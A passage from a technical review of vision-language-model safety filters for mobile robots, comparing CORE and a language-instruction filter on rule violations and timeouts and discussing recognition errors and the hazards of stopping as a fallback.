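| Obstacle avoidance only | 0 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 0 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| Rules written in advance by a language model | 5 of 30 | 28 of 30 | – | – |
| CORE | 28 of 30 | 29 of 30 | 13 of 15 | 13 of 15 |
| CORE with the correct rules supplied | 29 of 30 | 30 of 30 | – | – |

With obstacle avoidance, the robot entered every hazard, because a line of cones has gaps wide enough to pass through. CORE's violation rate was 7% in simulation and 13% on the Spot, where the Wilson interval is 4% to 38%. This interval is probably too narrow, since the 15 trials repeat three tasks five times each.

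None of CORE's failures came from the barrier function. In simulation, the VLM twice failed to identify a hazard in time, and noisy depth readings once caused the system to detect an obstacle that wasn't there. On the Spot, one failure came from an overcautious rule, and the rest came from objects that the system misdetected or mislocated.

CORE also has a statistical guarantee that the robot stays out of hazards on at least 90% of trips. The proof uses an upper bound on how close the nearest undetected hazard is likely to be. Each new image lowers this bound, so the robot must drive slowly enough to collect enough images. In a separate test on 100 images, the VLM was right about unsafe areas 85% of the time and took 4.1 seconds per image. At 0.4 m/s, the robot would get two answers while crossing the 4 m that must be clear at the start for the guarantee to hold. The VLM would miss a hazard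 both times in about 2% of cases if its errors were independent, or 15% if it always repeated its errors on the same scene. Ravichandran and colleagues allow for repeated errors by using a cautious detection rate and reserving a third of the permitted risk for scenes in which the VLM can't detect the hazard at all.

The images came from the same set-up as the experiments, so the 90% figure may not hold in a different kind of building. A 10% limit also permits an average of two violations a day for a robot that makes 20 trips daily.

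### The cost in completed tasks

Some safety rules come from the people around the robot, such as "move slowly near the bed". Feng, Zhang and Bansal (2025), a different group from the one behind PreNav, built a filter for such instructions in *From Words to Safety*. GPT-4o turns each instruction into a short form with an object, a distance and a speed limit. Two vision models outline the object. Then, at every control step, the filter simulates possible movements over the next few moments and looks for the one with the best worst-case margin:

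$$V = \max_{\text{commands}}\ \min_{k}\ l(x_k),$$

where $l(x_k)$ is the margin at simulated step $k$. If the planned movement keeps a margin of more than 0.25, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it takes the safest movement the filter found. For a vague instruction like "be quiet around the bed", $l$ is the larger of two margins, one for distance and one for speed, so the robot may be either far away or slow.

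The filter samples only 50 command sequences per round and looks only a short way ahead, so it has no formal guarantee. The next table gives its results in simulation with perfect sensors and a limit of 35 seconds per run. The counts are calculated from the published percentages.

| Type of rule | Runs | Reached the goal and kept the rule | Broke the rule | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
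| Don't go underneath | 25 | 23 | 0 | 2 |
| Keep a distance | 10 | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| Move slowly near something | 30 | 27 | 2 | 1 |
| Two rules at once | 15 | 11 | 1 | 3 |
| Vague warnings | 10 | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 90 | 75 | 3 | 12 |

On the same 90 runs, a filter that only avoided obstacles broke the rule 60 times and ran out of time 11 times. Obeying the rules therefore added almost no timeouts overall, though with vague warnings it had four timeouts, compared with none for the obstacle-only filter.

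Poor outlines of the areas to avoid can make failures much more common. Feng and colleagues also tested a version of the method from *Updating Robot Safety Representations Online from Natural Language Feedback* (2024), which tends to mark far too large an area around an object. With rules such as "avoid the rugs", the oversized areas kept the robot from reaching its goal in 45% of runs, compared with 5% for the new method. The robot also broke the rules in 30% of runs with this version and in none with the new method.

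The 2024 paper also shows why the obstacle filter is still needed. In a test on a small physical robot, the planner had information about an area behind caution tape, and the robot drove around it. But the robot hit ordinary obstacles because nothing enforced the plan.

### Measured distances and recognised hazards

*Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation* (2024), which applies barrier functions to robot arms, describes common-sense constraints as "invisible" in a 3D map. A laser scanner can measure that something solid is 40 cm away, but not that the floor is wet or that the room is a nursery. Rules therefore differ in how much they depend on recognition:

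| Rule | What the robot must measure | What it must recognise |
|---|---|---|
| Keep 0.5 m from anything solid | Distance | Nothing |
| Keep 0.5 m from people | Distance | People |
| Stay off the wet floor | Its own position | The hazard and how far it extends |
| Stay out of the nursery | Its own position | The room |

The limit in the first rule depends on the sensors, brakes and control software, which engineers can test without knowing what anyone will ask the robot to find. The other rules depend on the same kind of recognition whose errors send robots to the wrong object. If a room is labeled wrongly, a barrier function fails, and so does a temporal-logic ban. CORE's failures fit this pattern.

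A rule about distance can still depend on what the VLM recognizes. Sakano and colleagues' design includes a rule to stay 1 m from obstacles, but their robot has only a camera, and its cost map marks obstacles only where the VLM labels them, so an obstacle that the VLM overlooks gets no buffer.

A developer can sometimes base a limit on measured distance or position instead of object recognition. Making the robot keep the same distance from every solid object as from people would protect people it fails to recognise, but a robot 50 cm wide would then need an opening of 1.5 m and couldn't pass through an ordinary door. A lower speed limit near all objects would be less restrictive. For the nursery, the owner could draw the forbidden area on a map, so the robot would only need to know its own position. That isn't possible in a building the robot has never seen, which is where open-vocabulary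 search is most useful.

### When stopping is unsafe

Most of these filters treat stopping as the safe fallback. The Safety Chip halts a robot that can't propose an acceptable action. Feng and colleagues' filter needs to look only a short way ahead because the robot can brake within a few steps. In CORE, standing still satisfies the barrier function whenever the robot is in a safe area.

That last condition can fail. If a new image shows that the robot is already 40 cm inside a hazard, then $h = -0.4$. The barrier function then requires the robot to move towards the edge at 0.1 m/s or more, so standing still violates it. CORE's proof excludes this case by assuming that the robot detects every hazard before entering it. A parked robot can also break the 0.5 m rule when somebody walks up to it, so no controller can guarantee that rule unless the rule also limits what people do.

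Even a stop that breaks no rule can cause harm. A robot that halts in a doorway during a fire blocks the way out, and one that halts on a ramp may roll. Sakano and colleagues' architecture, which they also intend for drones, makes the robot pause and plan again when its battery runs low. A drone would have to hover while it did so, draining the battery further.

A safer fallback would send the robot somewhere out of the way, but getting there requires a working map and a clear route, and the robot may have stopped because it had neither. The published results also don't show how often a stop creates a new hazard. Feng and colleagues count a stuck robot as a timeout wherever it is standing, so the robot may have been blocking a passage in some of the 12 timeouts in their tests.
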